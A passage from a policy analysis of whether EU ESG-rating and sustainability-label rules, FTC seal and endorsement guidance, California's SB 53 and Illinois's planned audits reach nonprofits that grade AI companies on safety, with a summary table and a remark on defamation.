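Almost none of these safeguards are compulsory for an unpaid nonprofit. Lawmakers have mostly regulated people who sell ratings, businesses that display labels and, more recently, AI companies.

The EU's ESG ratings regulation began to apply on July 2, 2026, according to Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*. Existing raters had until November 2 to apply for permission to continue. Other firms may keep distributing those raters' scores while ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, considers the applications, according to its *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026). Britain will require ESG raters to be authorized from June 29, 2028, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026).

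The European Union regulation exempts nonprofits that publish ratings for non-commercial purposes, unless they charge companies to be rated or charge users for access. The preamble encourages exempt nonprofits to follow the transparency rules where they can. The regulation covers raters based outside the EU only when they supply ratings to European clients by subscription or contract, so an American nonprofit that posts free grades on its website falls outside the regulation on both grounds.

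The regulation defines an ESG rating by its content, which can be social or governance factors, whatever the rating is called. Anyone who sells investors a score for how well AI companies are governed might therefore need authorization. A score for an AI model probably wouldn't count, because the regulation covers ratings of organizations and financial products. Even where the regulation applies, public authorities can make a rater publish its method but can't interfere with the content of a rating, such as the grade it gives Anthropic.

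Labels come under a different law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024). Since September 27, 2026, it has barred businesses from showing consumers a sustainability label unless the label comes from a public authority or is based on a certification scheme. An independent third party has to oversee the process, according to the European Commission's short guide to the law, also titled *Directive (EU) 2024/825*. Worthington's *Are businesses prepared for the EU's ban on non-certified Sustainability Labels?* explains that firms that break the ban risk fines and injunctions.

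The ban would cover an AI safety badge only if the authorities treated safety as a social characteristic, which isn't obvious. Vedder's *ECGT Guidance Document* (2024) makes clear that the ban applies only to sales to consumers, so it wouldn't protect the large customers who matter most to Anthropic's revenue. A nonprofit could publish a grade on its own site without a certification scheme, but a company that turned the grade into a badge for its chatbot might be breaking the law.

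In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive business practices and publishes guidance on what it considers deceptive. Its Green Guides, which cover environmental marketing, treat broad claims such as "eco-friendly" as presumptively misleading, according to the legal commentary site JD Supra. The same reasoning applies to seals. If a seal doesn't explain its basis, shoppers are likely to assume that the product is good for the environment in general, so the seller should state which benefits the certifier evaluated. This is the clearest official recognition that a seal can give a product unearned credit, although the Green Guides don't cover AI safety. Under the FTC's separate guidance on endorsements, advertisers should disclose connections with an endorser, such as payment, that would affect how much people trust the endorsement.

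The FTC could use its general powers against an AI company that quoted a ranking deceptively, or against a business that sold worthless safety seals. TRUSTe was a for-profit business when it settled with the FTC. A genuine nonprofit is mostly outside the FTC's authority, which covers corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members.

A newer law, California's SB 53, applies directly to AI companies. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It is the closest thing to a law against safety-washing. It would be hard to use against a company that truthfully advertised its safety rank, though a prosecutor could argue that the advertisement was misleading if it left out a D+ for existential safety.

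Illinois will require large frontier developers to have independent audits from 2028. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Paying auditors from a common fund, assigning them at random and repeating some of their checks would be easier to introduce before the first audits than after companies and auditors have got used to working together.

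The FTC also opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 over possible violations of consumer protection law. This shows that the agency thinks its existing powers may be enough, though an inquiry is not a finding that either company misled anyone.

| Law or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Who has to follow it | Does it reach an unpaid nonprofit endorser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on ESG raters | Applies since July 2026 | Raters that operate commercially in the EU | No, unless it charges companies or users |
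| EU directive on sustainability labels | Applies since September 2026 | Businesses that sell to consumers | Not for publishing a grade |
| FTC guidance on seals and endorsements | Current | Advertisers and commercial endorsers | Generally no |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier AI developers | No |
| Illinois audit requirement | Starts in 2028 | Large frontier AI developers | No, unless a developer hires it as an auditor |

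The older law of defamation does apply to nonprofits, so a company can sue one that publishes a false and damaging statement of fact about the company. This gives a cautious ranker a good reason to check its evidence before giving xAI a failing grade, but no reason to be as careful before praising Anthropic.
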